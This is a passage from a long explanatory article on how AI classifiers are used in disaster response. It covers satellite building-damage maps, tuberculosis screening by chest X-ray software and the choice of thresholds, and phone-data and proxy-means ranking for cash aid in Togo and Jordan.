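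The satellite labels generally showed less damage than the drone labels. The two sources gave similar totals for destroyed buildings and differed most over major and minor damage. If the same holds for earthquakes, fAIr's count of 821 destroyed buildings is more reliable than its count of 18,409 with minor damage, which make up 83% of the buildings it flagged. The audit covers only hurricanes, and without ground inspections it cannot establish that the drone labels were right. It does show that a model could match its satellite labels perfectly and still disagree with labels made from closer drone photographs.

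Some models also judge a building partly by its surroundings. Damage tends to cluster, so a model can score well on a benchmark by marking every building on a ruined street as damaged. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine damage models for this shortcut on xBD in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*. All nine missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. The researchers then cut buildings out of their images and pasted them, unchanged, into other neighbourhoods. Excluding floods, the seven models in this test classified 73% to 87% of intact buildings as damaged once they were placed among ruins. They still recognised only 11% to 23% of damaged buildings after these were moved to an intact street. When the researchers erased the building and left its ruined surroundings, the models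 classified the empty site as damaged in 56% to 89% of cases.

Isolated damage may be rarer in benchmarks than in earthquakes. In xBD's non-flood disasters, 10% of damaged buildings had mostly intact surroundings. In İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes, the figure was 43%. A benchmark score would then be a poor measure of how well a model classifies the buildings that a search team is most likely to overlook. fAIr's model was not one of the nine, but it was trained on the same dataset, and HASTE's network also takes each building's surroundings as input. Two systems that judge a building by its surroundings would both mislabel a sound house in a ruined street as damaged, so their agreement would not show that they were right.

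Guo and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which adds two small models to an existing one. One sees only the building, and the other was trained on buildings with swapped surroundings. The combination reduced the number of intact buildings labelled damaged because of their ruined surroundings by 40% to 69%. Detection of real isolated damage improved for some of the nine models but worsened for others. This evidence fits well with HOT's own advice to treat the labels for single buildings as advisory and rely on the neighbourhood layers.

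### Effects on decisions

UNDP says early estimates from its assessment system, which combines satellite damage detection with engineering models, helped Venezuela's government choose priority municipalities and decide where to send engineers. On 29 June the system estimated that there were 1.2 million tonnes of rubble, with a warning that field inspections had to confirm the figure. By mid-July, better imagery and field checks had raised it to 2.1 million. An early estimate that is 43% too low may still be good enough for deciding where to send the first trucks, but it would be a poor basis for a clearance contract.

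UNDP also says its imagery supports the field evaluations that determine which apartments are safe, which need repair and which the authorities must demolish. In these decisions, a false positive can lead to a family losing its home. Manzini and colleagues' audit cites a 2024 US National Academies study of Lake Charles, Louisiana, after Hurricane Laura. Agencies there accepted drone images in place of ground inspections, and mistakes by the people labelling the images led to the demolition of repairable houses, at great cost to the owners and the agencies. No AI was involved, and the images were far sharper than a satellite's. After this over-reliance on images, the agencies refused to use virtual inspections in later disasters, a blanket rejection that may have been equally ill-suited to simpler tasks.

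A damage flag that is enough to justify visiting a house is not enough to justify demolishing it, because a mistaken demolition cannot be undone and an engineer can usually inspect the house first. An agency that uses the same map for both decisions therefore needs a higher standard of proof for demolition.

Responders do not always ask for the figures that would help them set such standards. Manzini, Perali and Murphy trained 91 disaster practitioners to use a damage model for drone images and received only one question about how well it performed. The practitioners cared more about whether the output fitted into their existing work. During Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, members of the research team checked every output by hand before emergency managers saw it. They had only 415 buildings to check, and the same approach would not be feasible for 72,000.

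The team used a related model to map road damage in the same two hurricanes. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners said they inspected reports of damage at once, to see whether the road would stop their vehicles, and largely ignored the many roads marked clear. They tolerated false positives much better than misses, and accepted more errors if the map came sooner. These remarks come from conversations about roads, so they are only suggestive for buildings. Ignoring a "clear" label is wise if it means that drivers don't assume the road is passable. But if it means that nobody checks those roads, responders will correct the model's false positives and leave its misses in place.

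## Tuberculosis screening by chest X-ray software

Tuberculosis programmes can check a classifier's results by having a laboratory test a person's sputum for the bacterium that causes the disease. This is a better check than teams that use damage maps have, since they seldom go back to unflagged buildings. Testing everybody takes a lot of money and laboratory time, so many programmes take a chest X-ray first. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores the image, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, for abnormalities that suggest tuberculosis of the lungs. People whose score is above a threshold give sputum for a confirmatory test, often a molecular test called Xpert. People below it usually aren't tested, although some programmes also test anyone with symptoms.

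The software's main attraction is that it doesn't need a radiologist. An opinion article, Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026), cites World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 10.7 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024 and that health services detected only 8.3 million of them. It also cites the Global Fund, which finances health programmes, as saying that AI-assisted screening is used in more than 22 countries, including in mobile clinics in Pakistan.

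Other users include Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which has screened a poor district of Manila. The International Organization for Migration X-rays people before they migrate, and Gelaw, Kik and colleagues (2023) tested three products on its images in *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis*. Prisons could also use the software, since WHO's *Consolidated Guidelines* find that screening there may detect cases earlier and make the disease less common. Like a mobile clinic, a clinic in a displacement camp has many people to screen and few sputum tests. The harm from a false positive varies between these places. It might take up a villager's afternoon, delay a migrant's departure or put a prisoner in isolation until the test result arrives.

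### What WHO recommends

WHO reviewed CAD in 2016 but had too little evidence to make a recommendation. Since 2021, it has said programmes may use the software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. This covers screening, which looks for tuberculosis in a whole target group, and triage, which selects patients at a health facility for testing. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO (2025) kept it in a later guideline.

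In June 2025, WHO announced that six products had met its performance standards after an independent evaluation. WHO based its 2021 advice on three products, all of which have since had new versions, according to the announcement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and it wants a confirmatory test before anyone starts treatment.

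A clinic using an approved product still has to choose a threshold. In the studies behind the 2021 recommendation, WHO found that sensitivity and specificity varied substantially between settings, even with the same product and threshold. It therefore considers local calibration essential. In this field, calibration means using local data to choose a threshold, which does not turn the scores into probabilities.

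### Setting a threshold from local data

In 2021, WHO and its tropical disease research programme, TDR, published a calibration method in *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. A screening programme first decides where and for whom it will use the software. It then recruits people from that population one after another, X-rays them and tests everyone's sputum, whatever their CAD score.

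Routine screening doesn't test people with low scores, so its misses go unrecorded, as they do with damage maps. Suppose a clinic X-rays 10,000 people, tests the 3,000 with the highest scores and finds 180 cases. If 0.3% of the 7,000 untested people have tuberculosis, the clinic has missed 21 cases and its sensitivity is 90%. If 1% have it, the clinic has missed 70 and its sensitivity is 72%. The clinic's records would be the same in either case. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis*, a Ugandan study, collected sputum only from people who scored above 0.1 out of 1, so it had to estimate accuracy under different assumptions about tuberculosis in the people who weren't tested.

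The size of a calibration study depends on how precisely the programme wants to know its sensitivity, Se. For a margin of five percentage points either way, the toolkit's figures match the standard formula

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / 0.05²,

where n is the number of participants who have tuberculosis. An expected sensitivity of 90% requires 138 of them. If 2% of the population has the disease, the programme must recruit 138/0.02 = 6,900 people, and at the toolkit's assumed price of $13 a test, their sputum tests would cost about $90,000. The guess about sensitivity matters. If the true figure is 70%, the same 138 cases give a margin of about eight points. Where fewer than 1% of people have tuberculosis, WHO warns that the cost may become prohibitive.

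A case–control study is cheaper, because it combines 138 known patients with 138 people who tested negative. But patients in a clinic's records tend to be sicker than those a mobile team finds in the community, and advanced disease is easier to see on an X-ray, so the software would appear more sensitive than it will be in the community. WHO advises against using clinic patients to set a threshold for community screening.

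A programme that can't afford either study could at least test a random sample of its low scorers. Testing 700 of the 7,000 untested people in the example would find about two cases if the software's sensitivity were 90% and about seven if it were 72%. Pooling, in which a laboratory combines several people's sputum in one test, may make this cheaper. WHO now supports it, according to HealthDay's *New WHO Guidance Aims To Speed Tuberculosis Testing* (2026). Pooling should work well for low scorers, since nearly every pool would be negative.

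### Choosing between two thresholds

An online tool accompanying the WHO toolkit plots sensitivity against specificity and lists the cases found, cases missed, tests and costs at each threshold. Suppose a mobile clinic will screen 10,000 people, 200 of whom have tuberculosis, and is choosing between two thresholds. The table assumes that the sputum test detects every case referred to it.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
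|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 70% | 85% |
| Cases found | 180 | 160 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 40 |
| Sputum tests used | 3,120 | 1,630 |
| Tests per case found | 17 | 10 |
| Cost of tests at $13 each | $40,560 | $21,190 |

The lower threshold finds 20 more cases and uses 1,490 more tests, or about 75 tests and $970 for each extra case. The manager needs this figure rather than the averages of 17 and 10 tests per case, which mostly reflect high-scoring cases that either threshold would find. If the clinic has only 2,000 tests, it cannot use the lower threshold. If it has enough, the choice depends on whether finding one more person is worth 75 tests. This applies the general rule of setting a threshold by how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

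The online tool also displays Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 0.60 for the lower threshold and 0.65 for the higher one, so a manager who picked the threshold with the higher index would miss twice as many cases as at the lower one. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. When 2% of people have the disease, this treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a needless test, a ratio the clinic did not choose. WHO advises users to weigh the index against clinical relevance and the programme's priorities.

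A false positive adds the expense of another test and burdens the person screened, who has to give sputum and wait for the result. The referral may also reveal to relatives or an employer that the person is suspected of having tuberculosis, which carries stigma in many places. The confirmatory test should prevent most needless treatment, but it can be wrong too. If it were positive for 1 in 100 people without tuberculosis, about 29 people would start needless treatment under the lower threshold and about 15 under the higher one.

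A person with tuberculosis whom the software misses stays untreated and can infect others. NDTV (2026), reporting on new WHO guidance, notes that late detection lets the disease spread and that early diagnosis reduces deaths. A clear X-ray may also reassure someone enough that they ignore a cough that starts a month later.

WHO's tool calculates a dollar cost for needless tests but none for missed cases, which could push a budget-conscious manager towards too high a threshold. In the toolkit's fictional prison example, the figures correspond to about 100,000 prisoners, 3,000 of them with tuberculosis, and $20 a test. A threshold of 10 out of 100 misses only 14 cases and costs $614 for each case found. A threshold of 99 lowers that cost to $327 but misses 93% of the cases. However, the threshold of 10 sends about 92% of prisoners for a sputum test, so the software hardly reduces the laboratory's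 work.

### What the evaluations found

Early evaluations suggested that the software was about as good as human readers, but its false positive rates varied widely. *Towards Accurate Point-of-Care Tests for Tuberculosis in Children*, a 2022 review, reports a sensitivity of 90–92% and a specificity of 23–79%. Among the 9,800 people without tuberculosis in the mobile clinic example, this range would mean about 2,100 to 7,500 needless tests.

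In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) compared 12 commercial products fairly by running them on the same X-rays, taken from South Africa's national survey of 2017–2019. The sample included 258 people who had tested positive by Xpert or by culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacterium, and 516 randomly chosen people who had not. The developers did not see the images beforehand, apart from four test files that the researchers left out of the sample. An earlier comparison of 12 products had covered a mostly elderly group in which fewer than 1% had HIV, whereas 18% of the South African sample were known to have it.

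Lunit and Nexus did best, with AUCs of nearly 0.9. XrayAME, RADIFY and TiSepX-TB had AUCs below 0.8. The products also used their scales very differently. The table gives the median score for five of them, with the range of the middle half of scores in brackets.

| Product | People with tuberculosis | People without tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| JF CXR-2 | 0.95 (0.82–0.98) | 0.08 (0.01–0.62) |
| Lunit | 0.90 (0.70–0.96) | 0.02 (0.01–0.14) |
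| RADIFY | 0.54 (0.23–0.84) | 0.43 (0.00–0.59) |
| ChestEye | 0.46 (0.19–0.62) | 0.06 (0.03–0.14) |
| XrayAME | 0.45 (0.08–0.90) | 0.04 (0.01–0.17) |

At the threshold of 0.5 that some manufacturers recommend, ChestEye and XrayAME would each have missed more than half of the people with tuberculosis in this sample. Yet ChestEye ranked people fairly well, with an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.19, it would have flagged about three-quarters of those with the disease and fewer than a quarter of those without. A clinic that used 0.5 and found few cases might therefore blame the product for a problem caused by the threshold.

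The study probably overstates how many cases the software would find in a whole community. The survey took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so the sample excluded anyone who had tuberculosis but no symptoms and a clear X-ray. The software would probably have missed many of these people too. The study may also understate specificity, because most of the 516 people without tuberculosis had an X-ray that the survey's doctors thought suggested the disease. The software might raise fewer false alarms among ordinary residents. The ground truth was imperfect as well, since neither test alone confirmed all 258 cases. Xpert was clearly positive in 197 and culture in 189.

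A mobile programme in rural South Africa gives a better idea of community screening. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports on 9,914 participants, who gave sputum if they had symptoms or if their X-ray scored above 25 out of 100 on version 5 of the CAD4TB software. The programme confirmed 99 cases. A radiologist who didn't know the results judged 19 of those 99 X-rays normal. Version 5 was as sensitive as the radiologist but less specific, and version 6 was comparable to the radiologist on both measures.

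More recent evidence generally favours the better products. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*, a 2026 review, reports a sensitivity of 86–91% for products validated in sub-Saharan Africa, equal to or higher than that of general physicians. In a Cambodian community programme for older people and others at higher risk, *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis* found an AUC of 0.86 against Xpert. These figures depend on who was screened. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, used images from a programme in which 91.5% of participants had symptoms and 15.3% had tuberculosis. A team screening mostly healthy villagers should not adopt a threshold from such a group.

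### Age, HIV and earlier tuberculosis

Qin and colleagues found that the products generally performed worst for older people, people with HIV and people who had had tuberculosis before. Earlier tuberculosis can leave scars that the software may mistake for active disease. In people with HIV, tuberculosis less often produces cavities in the lungs, so there is less for the software to detect. WHO also reports lower specificity in people with HIV, but HIV status did not affect CAD4TB's performance in the rural South African programme.

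A programme could respond by setting a higher threshold for people with scarred lungs. This would reduce needless tests, but it could also miss cases in a group at greater risk of tuberculosis. In the South African survey, 35% of the people with tuberculosis had had it before, compared with 21% of those without the disease.

Separate thresholds also need much more data. Under the toolkit, each group needs 323 people with tuberculosis and as many without it if the expected sensitivity is 70%. Qin and colleagues had only 65 people with both tuberculosis and HIV, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about seven percentage points. Pooling data from several programmes would help if they used the same product and version.

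### When the software changes

Suppliers update their software often, and a new version can give the same X-ray a different score. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, has published preliminary results for two versions of CAD4TB. "Tests saved" is the share of Xpert tests a programme avoids compared with testing everyone.

| Threshold | Version 6: sensitivity | Version 6: tests saved | Version 7: sensitivity | Version 7: tests saved |
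|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 30% | 90% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 43% | 88% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 55% | 85% | 59% |

Version 7 is better than version 6. When both save 55% of tests, version 7 finds 88% of cases and version 6 finds 80%. But a clinic that upgraded from version 6 and left its threshold at 50 would go from missing 3 of every 100 cases to missing 10. It would also use far fewer tests, so its manager might see the change as a gain in efficiency.

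That drop in testing is a useful warning because, in this example, the share of people above the threshold would fall from 70% to 48% as soon as the clinic installed the update. WHO advises programmes to keep monitoring the share of images that the software classifies as abnormal and how often the software agrees with human readers and sputum results. A sudden change on the day of an update almost certainly comes from the software, because the population is unlikely to have changed overnight.

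A programme that has kept its original X-rays and test results can repeat the calibration without collecting thousands of new sputum samples. It can run the new software version on the old images and choose a new threshold from the results. WHO's model consent form asks participants to allow this reuse. The archive becomes less useful as the population or the X-ray equipment changes, but it is enough to detect a shift like the one between versions 6 and 7. This works only if the supplier announces updates and lets the programme delay them until it has done the check.

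Many programmes set thresholds less formally. The Stop TB Partnership lists four strategies, ranging from "set and forget" through adjustments during use to the full WHO/TDR study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how MSF adjusted its threshold in Manila. The team started at 25 out of 100 because this matched its radiologists' referral rate for sputum tests, which was 35% of people. Referrals rose to 37.5% within two weeks, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, 32.6% of people were above it and 4.9% of everyone screened had a positive Xpert result. After the team raised the threshold again, to 32, referrals fell below 25% and positive results fell to 4.2%.

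This method is practical, and over about a year the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases. But software that matches the radiologists' referral rate may still refer different people. The last change may also have led the team to miss many cases for the number of tests saved. For every 100 people screened, the team saved at least 7.6 tests and found 0.7 fewer cases, or about one fewer case for every 11 tests saved. In the mobile clinic example, raising the threshold saves 75 tests for each missed case. Some of the fall in cases found in Manila could reflect chance or a change in who came for screening. The team could not tell, because it sent people for sputum tests only if they scored above the threshold.

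In interviews for Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, MSF staff said the software let them screen more people, but stressed that they needed to understand its limits to set thresholds. Community members had mixed views on whether such "high-tech" tools were reliable.

### What the clinic would otherwise do

A clinic without a radiologist may reasonably prefer an imperfect software reading to none, but it has other options. It could screen by asking about symptoms or testing everyone's sputum, both of which WHO accepts. It could also ask a general clinician to read the X-rays, or send them to a radiologist elsewhere.

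The software does much better than asking about symptoms. In the rural South African programme, 78.8% of the people with tuberculosis had no symptoms and were tested only because of their score. In Qin and colleagues' sample, 57% of those with tuberculosis had no symptoms. If the mobile clinic's 200 cases were similar, a symptom questionnaire would identify between about 42 and 85 of them, while the software would identify 160 even at the higher of the two thresholds. The questionnaire might do even worse, because neither study tested people who had no symptoms and an apparently normal X-ray.

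The studies suggest that good software reads chest X-rays about as well as a radiologist and at least as well as a general physician, so where a competent reader is available, the main gains are speed and consistency. Clinicians and software can also work together. A clinician who reviews only the flagged images cannot catch cases the software missed, and the volunteers who checked the Venezuelan maps had the same limitation. If both read every image and either can refer the patient, they miss fewer cases but use more tests. A clinician who tends to defer to the software will add less in either arrangement.

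Testing everyone is the option that managers are most likely to dismiss too early. The 2022 review puts the cost of the software at around $8 per reading. For the mobile clinic's 10,000 people, the readings and the 3,120 sputum tests at the lower threshold would cost about $120,600. Testing all 10,000 would cost $130,000 and find up to 20 more cases. In general, the software saves money only if a reading costs less than

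price of a sputum test × share of people spared the test.

If the software spares 68.8% of people a $13 test, it saves money only when each reading costs less than $8.94, before counting the X-ray. According to HealthDay, newer tests cost less than half as much as many current ones. At $6.50 a test, the limit falls to $4.47, and testing everyone would cost $65,000, less than the readings alone. Software prices may also have fallen since 2022, so a programme should use its own quotes.

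Testing capacity is also a constraint. A site that can process ten sputum tests a day, the rate in one of WHO's examples, would need 1,000 working days to test 10,000 people and 312 to test only those above the lower threshold. Some people can't produce sputum, although WHO now also recommends tongue swabs. For a mobile team that spends a few days in each village, software will often remain the only feasible way to screen everyone.

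The objection is therefore a good reason to use the software in many clinics, but it doesn't justify a poorly chosen threshold. A clinic that uses ChestEye at 0.5 could change the setting to 0.19, and the only cost would be the additional sputum tests. The threshold matters more when there is no radiologist, because nobody else will look at the images the software scores as normal.

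## Choosing who receives cash aid in Togo and Jordan

A cash programme has no test for poverty comparable to the laboratory test that a tuberculosis programme can use to check its software. The nearest equivalent is a survey that adds up everything a household consumes. Togo's national survey of 2018–2019 asked about more than 200 items and took about three hours per household, which is too slow for an emergency. Agencies therefore use proxies, facts that are easier to collect and tend to accompany poverty, such as the material of a floor or the number of children. A proxy means test combines a few dozen of these facts into an estimate of the household's consumption, usually with weights fitted to a sample survey.

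Here the condition to detect is being poor enough to qualify for aid. The exclusion error is the share of qualifying people whom a programme leaves out, or 1 minus sensitivity. The inclusion error is the share of recipients who do not qualify, or 1 minus precision.

### How Togo ranked phone users

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. It had no social registry (a database of households' living conditions), so it used the occupations listed in the voter roll to identify informal workers around Lomé, the capital, and pay them. Later that year, it worked with GiveDirectly, a non-governmental organisation, to reach the rural poor. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), Aiken, Bellue and colleagues describe the method they developed for this expansion.

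The government first limited the programme to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. To rank the cantons, the researchers used an existing model that had estimated the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo from satellite images. They averaged these estimates for each canton, giving more weight to squares where more people lived.

The second step was to choose people within those cantons. In September 2020, interviewers phoned a sample of subscribers, 8,915 of whom gave usable answers about their households and possessions. The researchers used 12 of these facts to calculate each respondent's proxy means test score, which became the training label. They then matched respondents to their phone records, which show mobile-money transactions as well as who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which tower. From these records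 they computed roughly 900 to 1,000 features per subscriber, such as the number of contacts and the share of calls made at night. They trained a gradient boosting model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the label from the features.

The model could then estimate the poverty of any subscriber who had recently used the network, even if nobody had interviewed them. The programme used these estimates to rank people who registered from poorest to least poor. It had enough money for 29% of them, so it set the cut-off there.

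The labels were themselves estimates from a proxy means test, which explained about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. A version built for rural areas explained only 17% of the variation there. The phone model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test in the 2020 survey. The rural results therefore show how well phone records reproduce another proxy, and the model may be worse at identifying the people who consume least. Much of what the model learned was geographical. A version using only the features that record where people made calls still had a correlation of 0.35.

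### Errors under a fixed budget

Suppose that 10,000 people register, the budget covers 2,900 of them, and the programme wants to pay the 2,900 poorest. With TP for qualifying people who are paid, FP for others who are paid and FN for qualifying people who are left out,

TP + FP = 2,900 and TP + FN = 2,900, so FP = FN.

Each place given to someone above the line therefore excludes someone below it. In the rural evaluation, the phone model identified 47% of the poorest 29%. In this example, a programme using the model would pay 1,363 people who qualify and 1,537 who do not, and would leave out 1,537 who do. A lottery would reach about 841 of the 2,900 people who qualify. Overall accuracy would be 69% for the model and 71% for a programme that paid nobody.

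The harm done by a wrong inclusion depends on who receives the money. The cut-off in the rural survey was an estimated $1.18 a day, and 76% of respondents were below the international poverty line of $1.90. Paying someone who lives on $1.25 a day instead of someone on $1.15 is an inclusion error but does little harm, while paying a shopkeeper who lives on $4 does much more.

Even a perfect ranking would exclude some people who qualify, because the budget is too small. In the same survey, 53% of respondents were below an extreme poverty line of $1.43. With places for only 29%, at least 24 of every 53 extremely poor people would receive nothing. More generally, if Q people qualify and there are K places, the number of people wrongly excluded (FN) equals the number wrongly included (FP) plus Q − K. A better model can lower FN by reducing FP, but reducing Q − K requires more money.

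### Comparisons with maps and registries

Aiken and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing recipients and counted how many of the poorest 29% each one missed. For the rural programme, they used the 2020 phone survey and treated the proxy means test as the true measure of poverty. For a hypothetical national programme, they used the 2018–2019 survey, which measured consumption. The table gives the exclusion error for each method, which equals the inclusion error because the number of places is fixed.

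| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | No data | 40% |
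| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21%, in relative terms, compared with the geographic options that the government considered. Compared with targeting by canton, it reduced the error from 52% to 50% in the national simulation and from 67% to 53% in the rural programme. They also report that the phone model's exclusion errors were 9–35% higher than those of methods that need a full social registry. In the national simulation, the error was 50% for the phone model, 46% for the asset index and 37% for the proxy means test.

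Both findings can be true because they compare the phone model with different alternatives. Togo had no registry in 2020, and building one by visiting households typically takes months or years, according to *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of a similar method in Afghanistan. An official in Lomé who rejected the phone ranking because it missed half of the poor would have had to use a map that missed more. An official elsewhere who replaced a recent, detailed registry with phone records would exclude more poor people than before. The first official would be relying on the model too little and the second too much, even if its error rate were the same in both countries.

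The table also shows that a simple rule can do about as well as the model. Paying only farm workers would have missed slightly fewer poor people nationally than the phone ranking, and applicants could have understood the rule. In the rural cantons, where so many people farm, the phone model did better. Registry data is not always better either. In the phone survey, the asset index was no better than a lottery, perhaps because it depended mainly on whether a household had a toilet, a radio or a motorcycle.

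An agency that has both phone and survey data may be able to use them together. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, reports that in Afghanistan phone records identified ultra-poor households with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for assets and 0.71 for consumption. Combining phone and survey data raised the AUC to 0.78.

### People who never enter the data

These error rates all describe people with phones. The 2020 survey was conducted by phone, and the national simulation used only the 4,171 of 6,171 surveyed households that had given a number with recent activity. Households that gave no number were poorer, consuming an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. A programme that paid through mobile money could not reach people without access to a phone, even if it ranked everyone else accurately.

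Besides having a phone, people needed to have a voter card, hear about the programme and complete a registration menu on the phone, which took four attempts on average. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. The model selected 61% of the poor people who registered.

If 1,000 poor voters in those cantons had tried to register and succeeded at the average rates, about 400 would have tried, 290 would have registered and the model would have chosen 175. Of the 825 left out, the model would have wrongly rejected about 115, and the other 710 would not have registered. The true number chosen was probably lower, because 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent activity from which to estimate poverty. Halving the model's exclusion error would bring in fewer than 60 more of the 1,000, so radio announcements and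 help with registration might do more good.

A fairness audit can also miss people without phones. Aiken and colleagues found that the phone model was not systematically more likely to exclude women than men, but they compared only heads of household whose families had given an active number. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Women could therefore be much less likely to receive money even if the ranking was fair to every registered woman.

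### How the rankings age

Aiken and colleagues trained their model on a survey completed just before the expansion. To see what would have happened without that survey, they used a model trained on the earlier national survey, whose data were by then 18 months to two years old. Precision fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, which is most of the model's 8-point advantage over choosing the poorest prefectures. The two surveys also differed in how and where they questioned people, so the age of the data may not explain the whole loss. Old phone records were a further problem, because 21% of the numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

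Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, followed the same 505 phone users in Haiti from 2018 to 2021. When the researchers applied their 2018 model to the later data, the correlation between its predictions and the users' wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37. Households had changed places in the wealth ranking, and people had changed how they used their phones. More of them were using apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls and messages do not appear in an operator's call and text records. The pandemic probably contributed to these changes.

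New labels did not solve the problem in Haiti, where a model trained on the later survey had a correlation of only 0.32, lower than the old model's. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes the old model as 15–30% worse than the new one. All three correlations come from the same 505 people, a small enough sample that the difference could be chance, but phone records may also have become less informative about wealth. These people were better off than the original sample because poorer and less educated users were more likely to drop out before the second survey. In the original 2018 sample of 1,129, a model could hardly rank people within the poorest third, where the rank correlation was 0.06.

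Proxy means tests also become less accurate over time. *Moving targets*, a 2023 workshop paper by Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, measured this using repeated surveys of the same households in six countries. For a programme covering 30% of households, exclusion and inclusion errors rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year from an initial 37%. Most governments update their tests only every five to eight years, by which time the error would be roughly 46% to 51%. In Togo's national simulation, the proxy means test had a 13-point advantage over the phone model. If that advantage shrank by 1.7 points a year, a freshly trained phone model would match the test only when the registry was almost eight years old.

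In a preliminary draft of the paper, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock attribute about three times as much of the decline to outdated facts about households as to outdated weights. Updating the facts requires revisiting every household, which costs about $31 million in the median country, while refitting the weights requires only a new sample survey, which costs $1.3 million. They conclude that most programmes should do both every one to three years. With phone records, the agency has to pay only for new labels, because operators collect new records continuously.

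Other methods may stay accurate for longer. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research in Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test at first identified poor households better than their neighbours did. After one year, the neighbours' rankings were more accurate, partly because the traits communities considered better predicted future poverty.

Up-to-date labels must also measure the kind of need the program is meant to address. *Shooting a Moving Target* notes that proxy means tests predict a household's lasting income and can miss sudden losses even when the data are current. Researchers at the World Bank describe the same problem in national poverty estimates. In a crisis, a family's consumption may collapse while its house and furniture stay the same, and no algorithm can detect a change that its inputs don't record. Novissi's phone model learned from a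 proxy means test, so it was better suited to finding people who had long been poor than those the lockdown had just impoverished. The government had asked for the poorest people, but an agency that wants to compensate for lost income would need labels that record the loss.

An agency planning a phone-based programme should therefore collect labels shortly before each launch. If its labels are more than about 18 months old, it should assume, until a new sample shows otherwise, that the model has lost most of its advantage over a map. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* estimates that a phone survey takes several weeks, reaching an agreement with the phone companies takes at least a few weeks, and training the model takes several more. An agency cannot avoid this work by borrowing another country's model. Blumenstock (2018), in *Estimating Economic Characteristics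 with Phone Data*, found that a method developed in Rwanda also worked in Afghanistan when trained on local data, but that a model trained in one country could not estimate wealth in the other, which is an extreme case of distribution shift.

### Jordan's ranking of applicants

Jordan ranks households for cash aid using an application form and government records. The National Aid Fund, the state's social assistance agency, launched the Unified Cash Transfer programme, commonly called Takaful, in 2019 with World Bank financing. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes a two-stage selection process. The Fund first removes households that fail basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian head and living below the poverty line. It then ranks the rest using 57 indicators of income and wealth and pays those ranked poorest until the places run out. In the first half of 2022, more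 than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 70% went without.

It is not publicly known whether the weights on these indicators came from data or from officials. The ranking follows the proxy means test, which usually fits weights to survey data. The Fund said it set the weights for each region from Jordan's household expenditure survey, but the government also said it had amended some asset thresholds and income values, apparently by hand. Researchers at the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, who read the official description for Human Rights Watch, could not tell whether developers had assigned the weights or an algorithm had learned them. The Fund refused to publish the indicators and weights and said they were constantly changing.

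Where a weight came from matters little to a household but more to someone checking the system, because learned weights can be tested against the survey that produced them, while hand-set weights need a separate justification. Both kinds can be tested by their results. Jordan's government says a World Bank simulation with survey data showed that the ranking approximated households' poverty well. But Human Rights Watch was still asking the government to publish the exclusion and inclusion errors, which outsiders need to compare the ranking with Togo's.

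### Indicators that misread poverty

Several indicators can make a poor household look better off. The ranking treats higher electricity use as a sign of higher income, which may be right on average, but a poor family may use more because its flat is badly insulated or its refrigerator is old. Nearly everyone who discussed electricity with Human Rights Watch used 500–600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300.

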